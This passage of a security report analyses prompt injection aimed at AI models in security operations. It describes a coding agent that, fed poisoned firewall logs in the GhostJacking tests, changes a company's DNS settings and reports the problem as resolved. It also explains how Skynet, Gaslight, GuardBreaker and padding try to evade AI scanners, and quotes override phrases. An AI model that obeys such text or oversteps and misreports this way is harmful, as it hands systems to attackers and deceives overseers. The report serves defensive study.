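The report also gives results by file size, which allow a comparison across the same 100 scripts. Weighted by the number of scripts in each size group, average detection was about 67% with no added comments, 65% with one and 67% with twenty, so the drop to 53% almost disappears.

### How the same comment helps and hurts

The average does hide real differences between models. These figures again cover the same scripts throughout.

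| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate by 23 percentage points and raised another's by 10. A thousand comments raised the rate for five of the seven models.

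A reassuring comment about a script's safety can affect a model's verdict in two ways. The model may treat it as a description of the code, which makes the script look safer, especially if the code is hard to follow. Or the model may treat it as evidence of the author's intent. A cautious developer might write one such comment, but it is hard to think of an honest reason to write a thousand, so repetition should make the comments stronger evidence of malice. Cloudflare's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment measured verdicts and not the reasons for them. Irrelevant features of the comments, such as their language, also affected verdicts. One model detected 68% of the scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% of the same scripts with 1,000 Russian ones.

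The 99% figure is the models' recall on heavily commented malicious scripts. The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure false alarms and cannot show whether the comments are good evidence of malice. A model that called every script malicious would have scored 100%. If the models also called half of all harmless scripts with as many comments malicious, a malicious verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

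The table of comment shares also leaves out calls that produced no usable verdict. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. An attacker would benefit from these failures if the SOC's software lets through scripts that receive no verdict. The software should send those scripts to a person instead.

### Removing the comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code. Its figures suggest that this would help some models and hurt others, since removing every added comment would return detection rates to those in the first column of the table. Non-frontier model 1 would detect 90% of the scripts, up from 67% with twenty added comments. Non-frontier model 2 would detect 65%, down from 91% with a thousand, because the comments had been exposing the attacker.

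*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether removing comments from code helps models detect security flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one security flaw, and added different kinds of comments, some of which claimed that a security team had already approved the code. The misleading comments changed the detection rates of eight models by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Removing all comments lowered detection in the weaker models because honest comments had helped them understand the code. Giving the model the findings of a conventional code-scanning program worked better, raising detection to 96.9%.

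Thornton's task differs from malware analysis. The flaw was visible in a short sample, so a model could check a comment's claim against the code, while Cloudflare's scripts were several megabytes long. His comments also had to look plausible to a human colleague, so they could not include thousands of lines of reassurance.

A SOC can have the model judge the code with its comments removed, and have an injection detector or an analyst check the comments. This would not help with large files, where attackers can hide malicious code without writing anything to the model.

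### Blocked requests that reach an agent

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the poisoned text directly to the model. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, instead followed poisoned text through a production pipeline for his DEF CON 34 poster. He lists four things an attacker could gain: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and control over the agent's tools. He set out to determine which of these are realistic and which are theoretical. The abstract gives no success rates.

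At the same conference, in August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated the last of the four in an attack it calls GhostJacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how it works against Cloudflare's firewall. The attacker sends a web request that the firewall is sure to block, and the firewall records its text word for word. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent reads the planted text as a problem to fix. The agent then changes the company's DNS settings, which determine where its web traffic and email go, to point to the attacker, and reports the problem as resolved.

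According to Tenet, this attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Tenet ran exactly ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the agent was running Sonnet 4.6, which never tried to run a planted command in 160 of Shah's trials.

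The two set-ups differed in many ways, so we can't be certain that any one difference explains the gap. But Shah used a fixed set of attacks, while Tenet says it had one AI agent develop an attack on another and learn from each refusal which wording the target would accept. A low success rate on a fixed benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how often an attacker would succeed after practising on a copy of the agent.

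The agent also needs permissions that let it do damage. In a demonstration with another coding agent, Cursor, the agent could both read the firewall's records and change the company's settings. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a potentially vulnerable set-up of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens with the broader claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. The article says that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked, but these figures don't show how many of them give an agent control of either service.

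The firewall has already classified the request as hostile, so an injection detector's flag would be useful here mainly for keeping the text away from the agent. The "blocked" status may even make the record seem safe to pass on.

Tenet's attack on Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, passes the attacker's text through a trusted program. Anyone who finds a company's public Sentry identifier can submit a false error report containing a fake fix. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, reads the report and repeats the fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that trusts Seer then runs the attacker's code. A detector that screened only Seer's answer might miss the attack, and an analyst who received a flag on that answer would have to trace it back to find the attacker. It is better to screen the original report and keep a record of its source with everything derived from it.

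All reported GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), and nobody has confirmed a case in real use. An earlier version of the Sentry attack did work outside the laboratory. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Sentry responded by adding a content filter.

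Tenet sells protection against such attacks, but most of the measures it recommends work without its products and without recognizing an injection. They include blocking the agent's outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve each command. Shah likewise recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and checking each proposed command before it runs. These controls would have limited most of the damage in both sets of tests. They would not help with an analyst model that has no tools and only writes summaries, because the harm there comes from a person believing a false account of an attack.

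## Injection attempts found in malware and phishing email

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in those experiments. Since 2025, security companies have also found text addressed to AI tools in real attackers' malware and phishing emails. The "Notice to AI" comments that Cloudflare found are one example. Most published reports of such text include little or no testing, so they are better evidence of what attackers try than of what works.

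### Skynet

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines and shares them with researchers. The program, which its author had named Skynet, was half finished, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). It tried to read a private login key but printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

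The malware's author also included a badly spelled paragraph instructing any AI that read the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The Stack reports that he stored this text in a variable with an obscene name about AI, so it was clearly deliberate. Check Point could only guess whether he expected it to work.

The injection did not work on either model Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Two failures prove little, since a text that worked half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the result fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding that direct overrides never changed a label, even on a small model with no defences.

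The injected text in Skynet may have helped the defender slightly. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the model classified the file as malicious and flagged the attempted prompt injection. The model would probably have classified the file the same way without it, because Skynet also checked whether it was running on an analyst's virtual machine, which ordinary programs seldom do.

### FRUITSHELL and its copies

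Skynet was the first publicly documented case, but probably not the oldest. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) names FRUITSHELL as the oldest. FRUITSHELL is a short script that connects a victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. Google's threat intelligence group has reported its use in real attacks.

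FRUITSHELL begins with a two-line comment, addressed to language models, stating that the file only generates prime numbers and so does not need to be analyzed. The script contains no code that generates primes. The comment is mostly a false description and has none of the override wording in Skynet's paragraph, so matching against a list of suspicious phrases could easily miss it.

Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL. The comment's spread does not show that it works, since copying two lines takes an attacker almost no effort. The copying did help defenders, because searching for one sentence connected otherwise unrelated scripts. That search would miss reworded copies, so there may be more than nine.

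Such text may not come from a hostile source. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind, possibly the same comment, to a named red team instructor. A red team attacks an organization with its permission to test its defences. Fetterman also links to a copy of FRUITSHELL in a public code repository, where anyone can take it. A SOC that finds the comment may therefore be looking at an authorized test, like the contractor's scans among Yang and colleagues' benign triggers. It would still have to investigate, because the script gives control of a computer to whoever runs the other end of the connection.

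### Hades, Shai-Hulud and macOS.Gaslight

By June 2026, attackers were putting similar text in the software packages that developers download and build into their own programs. In the Hades campaign, malicious Python packages contained fake system instructions and text on forbidden subjects before the harmful code. One prompt instructed any model reading the file to ignore that code and report the package as clean. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an assessment that this could hinder simple systems that rely on a language model for the first check. Pattern rules, deobfuscation and behavioral rules still worked.

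SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions a different method in the leaked code of Shai-Hulud, malware that spread through JavaScript packages. The code contained a fixed string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analyzing the malware. Defenders can easily search for the string, and the attacker presumably cannot reword it without losing the effect.

The SentinelLABS report mainly covers a more elaborate injection attempt in macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs and gives an attacker remote control. SentinelLABS linked the program with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. A year earlier, Check Point's consultant had told The Stack that Skynet, which contained a similar attempt, was definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication.

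Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes. Software that sends files to a model usually puts markers around the contents to separate them from its own instructions. Gaslight's author copied that style of marker so that a model might mistake the messages for reports from the software. Some falsely report that the session has expired, that memory and disk space have run out, and that operations keep failing. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities. The author apparently wanted the model to treat its session as broken and cut the analysis short or refuse to continue.

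SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model. The closest evidence is Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, in which forged structure corrupted nearly all of an undefended model's summaries but few of its labels. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks supplied a verdict of "harmless", while Gaslight's author wanted the model to give no verdict.

Gaslight is the best example so far of a file that AI-directed text could have helped detect. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on May 22. Apple's built-in scanner began to detect it in early June, but only by its hash, so a version with a single changed byte would have escaped. None of VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a file without running it, had flagged it when SentinelLABS took a screenshot on June 23. A rule that looked for imitation prompt markers might have caught the file a month earlier, along with new versions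 that kept the text.

However, SentinelLABS found the sample through Apple's update and reports no detection based on the messages. A detection rule would also have to distinguish the imitation messages from real ones, because many legitimate programs contain error messages about full disks and expired sessions.

### GuardBreaker

At the end of August 2026, the security company ESET reported another technique, which it named GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used a script against a target in Ukraine to download MATCHBOIL, a program that installs other malware. A comment in the script contained a request for help making a nuclear weapon. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the aim was to make an AI scanner refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

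ESET calls this a very simple prompt injection. It is odd because the author wants the model to refuse his request. The comment doesn't tell the model to ignore anything, so a detector that looks for override instructions has little to match. A general safety filter would probably flag it. But if the SOC's software then blocked the whole file, or treated the model's refusal as a clean result, the filter would have done what the attacker wanted.

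ESET explains the comment's purpose but reports no case in which it stopped a scanner. The comment may also have been of little use to defenders, because Ukraine's national computer emergency team had already documented this chain of malware in July, the month before ESET's announcement, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences. This is plausible, since the group had checked for analysis tools such as IDA and Wireshark in other recent attacks.

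A request for help with a nuclear weapon is hard to explain innocently when it appears in the comments of a script that downloads a program, however a detector classifies the wording. In the log of a public chatbot, the same request would most likely be a joke or a test.

### Padding with no instruction in it

Some attackers try to get past AI filters with harmless text instead of instructions to the model. In May 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails that contained large amounts of such text in a font too small for people to see. One email held an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel, according to IT Brew. A filter that reads the hidden text along with the visible message may judge the whole email harmless.

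Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had first noticed the method about three months earlier and had counted a few dozen unique cases that week. He said, "We did not see it work," but he could imagine a situation where it would.

The word-frequency classifier described earlier shows how padding could work. Suppose the suspicious words in a 100-word phishing email add 6 to the sum in its formula, and the constant b is −2. The score is then

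1 / (1 + exp(−(−2 + 6))) = 0.98

Adding 1,900 words of newsletter makes each suspicious word a twentieth as frequent as before. If the value of each word is proportional to its frequency, and the newsletter's own words are neutral, the sum falls from 6 to 0.3 and the score becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(−2 + 0.3))) = 0.15

Padding may work less well on a language model, which does not add up words in this way and can notice one bad link in a long email. But very long padding could push the malicious part beyond the text that the model receives. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose author repeated one cheerful sentence tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's input.

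A newsletter contains no instruction to a model, so an injection detector has nothing to find in it. The sender's intention is also uncertain. Spammers were adding harmless words to email to get past statistical filters long before language models existed, and some of Sublime's phishers may have been targeting those filters. A detector might flag the email by accident because of its length, but it would do the same with any other long message.

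A better check is to compare the text a person would see with the text the software extracts. The two differ greatly when an email hides the text of a novel. The SOC could also give the model only the visible text and examine the rest separately. Legitimate newsletters sometimes hide a line or two for the inbox preview, so a rule should probably depend on how much text the sender has hidden, not just whether there is any.

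The cases need different kinds of check. The suggestions in this table come from the wording of each text, not from detector tests.

| Case | Type of text | Check that might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Direct override | List of suspicious phrases |
| FRUITSHELL | False description of the code | Search for the known comment |
| Shai-Hulud | Fixed string | Exact search |
| macOS.Gaslight | Forged messages from the analysis software | Search for imitation prompt markers |
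| GuardBreaker | Request on a forbidden subject | General safety filter |
| JavaScript package | One sentence repeated | Check for repetition |
| Sublime's emails | Hidden harmless prose | Comparison of visible and extracted text |

### What Talos counted

Talos built a tool called CAIRN to find malware that uses AI or tries to influence it. CAIRN works on file metadata, so researchers don't have to download or run the malware. It looks for embedded prompts, the web addresses of AI providers and text written to fool AI scanners, and sorts the results by how strong the evidence is.

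A prompt embedded in a program is not necessarily an injection. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Talos found with CAIRN, prompts four commercial language models to vote on its next action from a fixed menu, such as stealing data or injecting code. The copy that Talos examined had only placeholder credentials for the AI services, so it could not have worked as it stood. An attacker wrote its prompts, but they are addressed to the models the malware uses and would not mislead a model analyzing the program. Many ordinary programs also contain prompts because they send requests to a model, so a rule that treated every embedded prompt as a sign of malice would flag them too.

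Fetterman reports 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain text targeting the defender's model. They belong to four families (groups that share code or other features): FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Samples within a family are often near-copies, so the number of authors who independently decided to include such text may be much closer to four than to 84.

### The 35% figure

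Talos also tested whether such text works. Fetterman concludes that it is easy to add but works inconsistently, and that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The typical technique must have done worse. The success rate at a particular SOC could be much higher or lower, because it depends heavily on the model, as Shah's tests with cloud logs showed.

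A rate of 35% could also arise in two ways. The injection may have worked on each model about a third of the time, more or less at random. A SOC could then run its analyst model three times on each file and escalate the file if any run found a problem. All three runs would fail only about 4% of the time (0.35³). Alternatively, the injection may have worked every time on a third of the models and never on the rest. Repeating the analysis with the same model would then not help, but using a different model might help a great deal.

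The figure also matters for deterrence. If the intruder with a stolen password in the earlier example had a 35% chance of hiding the attack instead of 5%, the SOC would have to investigate about 39% of its flags (42 of the 109 a day) instead of 6% to deter him. This estimate exaggerates the attacker's advantage wherever the model's verdict is only one of several checks, because steering the model is not enough to hide the attack there.

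UAC-0099's behavior suggests that screening does not yet deter every capable group. The group is fairly careful, since it checks for analysis tools, but it left a conspicuous comment in a script that leads to malware only it uses. Perhaps it did not expect anyone to search for such comments, or perhaps it thought the chance of a refusal was worth the risk.

### Does the text have to be readable?

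Fetterman argues that text of this kind must always be plaintext (readable and not encrypted) and is therefore always detectable. The plaintext requirement holds for the simplest kind of pipeline, in which a program extracts the readable strings from a file and passes them to a model. Encrypted text would reach that model only as gibberish, so an attacker has to leave the injected text readable in the file, where a detector can also read it.

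Other pipelines decode text before it reaches the model. A sandbox runs a suspicious program in isolation, and the program may decrypt its strings or assemble them from pieces as it runs. If the model then receives the contents of the program's memory, it can read text that no search of the original file could have found. This is a realistic possibility. Skynet's author encrypted most of the program's strings, and Check Point shows the injection as it appeared in memory, along with the code that constructed it.

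An agent may decode and read text that was still encoded when the SOC screened the file. Check Point describes set-ups in which a model works directly with reverse-engineering software, sometimes with permission to run commands. Such a model can find an encoded string and decode it with a tool. Models can also read some simple encodings without a tool.

Injected text usually has to become readable before the model can follow it, but this may happen long after the file arrives. A SOC that screens only the original file will miss text that appears later, so it should also screen whatever the sandbox and the agent's tools return, in the form the model receives. The extra screening decisions for each file create more chances of a false flag.

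Encoding also has a drawback for attackers, who seldom know how a SOC processes files. An encoded sentence works only if something decodes it, while a plain comment can reach almost any pipeline. This may be why FRUITSHELL's comment is in plain English. CAIRN's method could also make readable text look more common than it is, because a search that relies on metadata will mostly find text that was readable without running the file.

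The second half of the claim is weaker, because a detector can examine any readable text but may not recognize it as an injection. Shah's poisoned logs were all readable, for example, and the detectors missed nearly all of them. Once analysts know a sentence, they can find every exact copy, but its first use is harder to find. Sublime's hidden newsletters are also readable, but they contain nothing that an instruction detector could recognize.

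### How these samples were selected

Talos's survey covers confirmed malware families, so all 84 of its samples were malicious. Fetterman says that CAIRN actively seeks out text addressed to AI scanners, but the survey would not have counted harmless files containing such text, however many existed. It therefore doesn't show how likely a file with such text is to be malware.

VirusTotal's files are a biased sample, because people tend to upload files they already find suspicious. Security companies then choose which finds to write about, and they have good reason to prefer new techniques and government-backed groups. By the time a case becomes public, there is little doubt that whoever wrote the injection was hostile.

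In an invented example, a collection holds 10 million malicious files and 90 million harmless ones. Text addressed to an AI scanner appears in 84 of the malicious files and eight of the harmless ones, so 84 of the 92 files with such text, or 91%, are malicious. The text is about 95 times as common in malware as in harmless files, which makes it strong evidence that a file is malicious.

Now suppose that 756 harmless files contain such text. Of the 840 files with the text, 84 are malicious, which is 10%, the same as in the whole collection. The text is equally common in malicious and harmless files, so its presence is no evidence that a file is malicious. A survey that examined only malware would report the same 84 samples in either case.

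An analyst would want even stronger evidence for a file like Gaslight that the antivirus engines had cleared. Suppose that one such file in 10,000 is malicious. The injection text alone would raise that probability to 50% only if it were about 10,000 times as common in the malicious files as in the harmless ones. The record so far can't establish such a ratio, because nobody counted the harmless files.

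The samples are also weak evidence of how often a SOC will see such text. Skynet's unfinished state suggests some of the published cases are experiments that nobody has used in an attack. Injections may therefore be rarer in a company's own files than the number of published cases implies.

Selection can also hide successes. If an injection causes an AI scanner to pass a file, and no person or other tool looks at it again, the file never enters anyone's collection. Wescott said he did not see the padding work, but an email that got past every filter would be among the hardest for him to find. The published failures are real, but they come disproportionately from attacks that something else caught.

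## Harmless text that addresses AI systems

The malware surveys did not count harmless files, so they could not show how common harmless text addressed to AI systems is. Counts of such text on the public web, published in 2026, partly fill that gap.

### Why a message to the analyst looks hostile

The argument that any attempt to address a defensive model is hostile works best for fields that people don't normally fill in, such as the user agent. Nobody puts a sentence there by accident. Someone who writes one telling an AI analyst to close the alert must have guessed that a model reads the company's logs, and must want a particular verdict from it.

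A username field can contain a harmless prompt because people sometimes paste the wrong text into login boxes. An employee might paste a request meant for a chatbot, for example. But few people other than those who work with a SOC's model would have instructions for it on their clipboard.

One of the web counts gives this argument some support. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed pieces of text addressed to AI systems, intended for data scrapers, search engines, customer support agents, hiring software and agents that carry out tasks. It has no category for security models, which suggests that people with ordinary reasons for writing to an AI seldom write to one used by a SOC. But the search used 3,963 phrases based on known injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, so it could easily have missed a polite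 note to a virus scanner or a false description like FRUITSHELL's.

### What the web counts found

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed that 12,075 of them addressed a model. Many of the others were tutorials, documentation, code or news articles. The confirmed texts were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million.

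The researchers accepted every match in a response header, a field that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Only about 30% of the matches elsewhere addressed a model. Google, which published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026, also found that most of its initial matches were harmless text about injection.

Eight pages in a million is close to the ten injections in a million events assumed in the earlier examples, so a SOC that screened every page its employees visited could find about as many notices and protests as attacks. The rate was lower on the most popular sites, however.

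The full collection contains 15,387 texts from 2,042 hosts (separate site or server addresses). It also includes texts found through two services that scan internet-connected servers. The shares add up to more than 100% because one text can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Texts | Share of texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
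| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The paper classifies disruptive text as offensive. Most of these texts tell the model to produce garbage, such as random numbers. But at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both disruptive and protective text, because the host counts for the two kinds add up to more than the total. Many owners may have been trying to protect their data by spoiling their pages for scrapers.

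The hostile share of AI-directed text on the web therefore depends mostly on whether garbage text counts as hostile. If only promotion, data theft and destructive commands count, the share is at most 11%. If all disruption counts too, it could be as high as 68%. Even the higher figure is little evidence of intrusion, since someone who wants to ruin a scraper's data is not trying to break into the network of a company whose employee reads the page.

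*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a different mix of aims. The most common were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, destructive commands made up only about 1% of the texts. The difference may come partly from Unit 42's data, which is telemetry from a security company rather than a general archive of the web.

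Unit 42 also rates texts by the harm they could do if a model obeyed them, so it treats an order to delete a database as critical. Google looked at similar orders and thought that most came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google doesn't say what share of the texts falls into each category. It reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

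### A protest about cabbage

Website owners traditionally use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. They have added requests aimed specifically at AI crawlers, a practice that Liu (2025) tracked over time. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, argues that such requests don't work because AI companies have knowingly ignored them. He decided to end each of his blog posts with a hidden instruction for a language model to print the word "cabbage" a hundred thousand times. He hoped this would waste the scraper's money and perhaps even crash the model.

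Unit 42 rated Bailey's text low severity, a class it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious. But it put the URL of one of his posts in its list of indicators of compromise, which security teams use to find break-ins. A SOC that loaded the list into its SIEM without reading Unit 42's article could get an alert when an employee opened the post, an essay about accessibility settings.

Unit 42's article opens with an instruction to AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A detector would be right to flag this instruction as AI-directed text, although a security company wrote it to protect its readers.

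Concealment on a web page shows that a text is meant for machines, but it is weak evidence of the author's motive. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the texts in their collection were invisible to visitors. More than half were in response headers, where nobody would normally see them. Bailey hid his sentence so that it would not bother human readers, including those who use screen readers.

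Repeated wording is also ambiguous evidence of coordination. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint thought shared templates on several domains pointed to organized tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts they studied, but saw no evidence of coordination. People may copy an idea they like. For example, in the version of the cabbage essay that Bailey and Bell published on Piccalilli, a site for web developers, Bell says the site will probably start doing the same.

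A model can follow instructions embedded in text even when the writer meant no harm. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize 100 web pages in four formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models that received plain text followed it 8% of the time. An analyst model may face a similar risk if the SOC's software strips the formatting before passing the text on.

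### Résumés, papers and coding assistants

Unit 42 mentions hidden "hire me" prompts in résumés, like the one in David C's example, and hidden requests for favourable reviews in academic papers. Concealment is better evidence of bad faith in these documents than on a blog, because a recruiter or reviewer expects to see the whole document. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 texts, on 23 hosts, that promoted a job candidate. Some employers put instructions in application forms to catch applicants who let an AI agent fill them in.

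Software developers often keep files alongside their code with instructions for AI coding assistants, such as how to build the program, which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. These files consist almost entirely of orders to a model, so it is reasonable for a detector to flag them, and a SOC that scans a company's code may find hundreds.

However, an attacker can also plant instructions where instructions to an AI are normal. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes a version of Amazon's Q extension for a code editor that contained planted instructions to delete local files and cloud resources, though syntax errors kept the code from running properly. Text that addresses an AI is almost no evidence of an attack in such files, so the SOC should check who changed the instructions and what the assistant would do if it followed them.

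### Tests, research code and decoys

Security professionals write some of the most convincing hostile text. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples that used AI or had AI branding. Unit 42 searched customer telemetry from December 2024 to June 2025 and found only 12 of the samples on customers' computers. Many of the others were research code or files that companies had uploaded to test their own defences.

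The review describes some signs that a file comes from research or security testing. Research samples often target the computer they run on or a private network, and keep detailed debugging messages that a real attacker would remove. Companies testing their defences tend to upload the same file several times in a short period, often during office hours in one time zone.

An attacker could easily fake some of these signs, for example by leaving debugging messages in a program, but he would lose more by faking others. Some research ransomware demands payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money, and a criminal who did the same would never get paid.

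Some of the 97% of samples that never reached those computers were ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it, which endangers anyone who downloads it. The review covers AI in malware generally and does not count text addressed to defenders' models. Its telemetry ended the month Skynet appeared, so it can't show how common such text has been since.

Recorded Future gives two examples of research that looked like crime. PromptLock drew attention as the first AI-powered ransomware before it turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper. MalTerminal could produce ransomware, but it could also write a report analyzing the malware it had made, so Recorded Future thinks it was almost certainly not hostile. Recorded Future also describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, although attackers have used it too.

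Defenders also plant text addressed to AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 decoys on 18 hosts that told visiting AI agents to contact an outside address or reveal themselves in some other way. A SOC that uses such decoys should keep a list of them, because it may otherwise mistake them for attacks.

### Four kinds of text

These exceptions are much rarer for some texts than for others. An analyst who reads a flagged text could put it in one of four groups.

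| Text | Example | Innocent reasons to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses injection | A tutorial that quotes an attack | Teaching, news, reporting a problem |
| Addresses any AI | A notice to crawlers | Privacy, protest, jokes, instructions for a tool |
| Addresses a security model | A comment telling an AI scanner that a program is safe | Authorized tests, research, frustration with false alarms |
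| Asks a security model to overlook a hostile act | Record B, with its database attack | Authorized tests, research |

Text further down the table is stronger evidence of hostile intent because the writer needs a more specific motive. Anyone interested in security may discuss injection, and anyone with a website may want to influence an AI. But a person who addresses a security model must expect one to read the text and must care about its verdict. Attackers and testers do. An honest developer might too if virus scanners keep flagging their program, but that explanation no longer holds if the program also steals passwords.

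A request to overlook suspicious activity also makes it very unlikely that the activity is accidental. A badly configured program can cause thousands of failed logins, and about half of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' data had an acceptable explanation, but a program would not accidentally ask an analyst to ignore its failed logins. The request doesn't rule out an authorized test, because a good tester imitates an attacker as closely as possible.

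A single hostile share for all AI-directed text would hide these differences. Suppose a SOC confirms 100 such texts in a month. Ninety address crawlers, chatbots or coding assistants, and two of those have hostile authors. Ten address a security model, and eight of those have hostile authors. The overall hostile share (h in the earlier formula) is 10%, but the share among texts addressed to a security model is 80%. These numbers are invented because none of the web counts has this breakdown.

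Unit 42's best example of a hostile text belongs near the bottom of the table. A scam page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The reviewer's job was to keep out scams, though it was not part of a SOC. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

### Where the text was found

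Where a SOC finds a text can matter as much as the wording. An order to return random numbers is an ordinary anti-scraping notice in a response header from a website an employee visited. The same order in the user agent of a request to the company's own server is stranger and could be a joke or a probe, because the sender put it there on purpose and the company may not be scraping anything.

The two middle groups differ more sharply inside the network. Employees write to chatbots and coding assistants all day, so their files and command histories normally contain text addressed to some AI, but not instructions for the SOC's model to ignore an account's activity. A rule for internal records should therefore look for text addressed to a security model, because a rule that matched all AI-directed text would mostly flag ordinary work.

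### The author and the sender

Even when a text is clearly hostile, the person who sent it may not have written it. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking such a button sends an AI assistant a URL containing an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If an employee clicked one of these buttons, the request would appear in a SOC's logs as coming from the employee's browser, and the employee would appear to be trying to manipulate the assistant.

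Websites raise the same problem. In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl data, the site's operator was responsible for about 81% of the texts. Most of the rest appeared in content the site hosted for outsiders, such as job advertisements, and a few appeared in users' comments. Blocking a whole site over one of these outside texts would punish the operator for something someone else wrote. The Piccalilli page also contains the cabbage instruction, but only because it reprints Bailey's essay.

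A SOC should therefore record the likely author and the sender separately. If a recruiter forwards a résumé with a hidden prompt, the applicant is the author and the recruiter's account has done nothing suspicious. If an AI agent repeats a decoy's words in a web form, the defender is the author, and the useful finding is that an agent sent them.

An intruder could exploit this distinction by disguising an injection as a report. He could open a help-desk ticket from a stolen account, quote an email he invented, and hope that the analyst model follows the quoted instructions while the SOC excuses the sender. An analyst can check Record C by looking for the original message in the employee's mailbox. If the mail system has no trace of it, the employee may have seen the sentence somewhere else, or whoever sent the ticket may have made it up.

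## From detection to alert in working security teams

Searching a mailbox for the original of a quoted email takes time, so a SOC can't do it for every flag. It needs rules for which flags a person reads and what happens to the record in the meantime. Practitioners have already written detection rules and exchange formats for suspicious prompts, but mostly for the related problem of misuse of a company's own AI models.

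### Indicators of prompt compromise

Thomas Roccia's indicators of prompt compromise add prompts to the network addresses, domains and file hashes that security teams already exchange. By his definition, which Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) quotes, such an indicator is a pattern in prompts submitted to a language model that suggests exploitation, abuse or misuse of the model. He describes four categories:

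- Prompt manipulation includes injections, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in comments or code.
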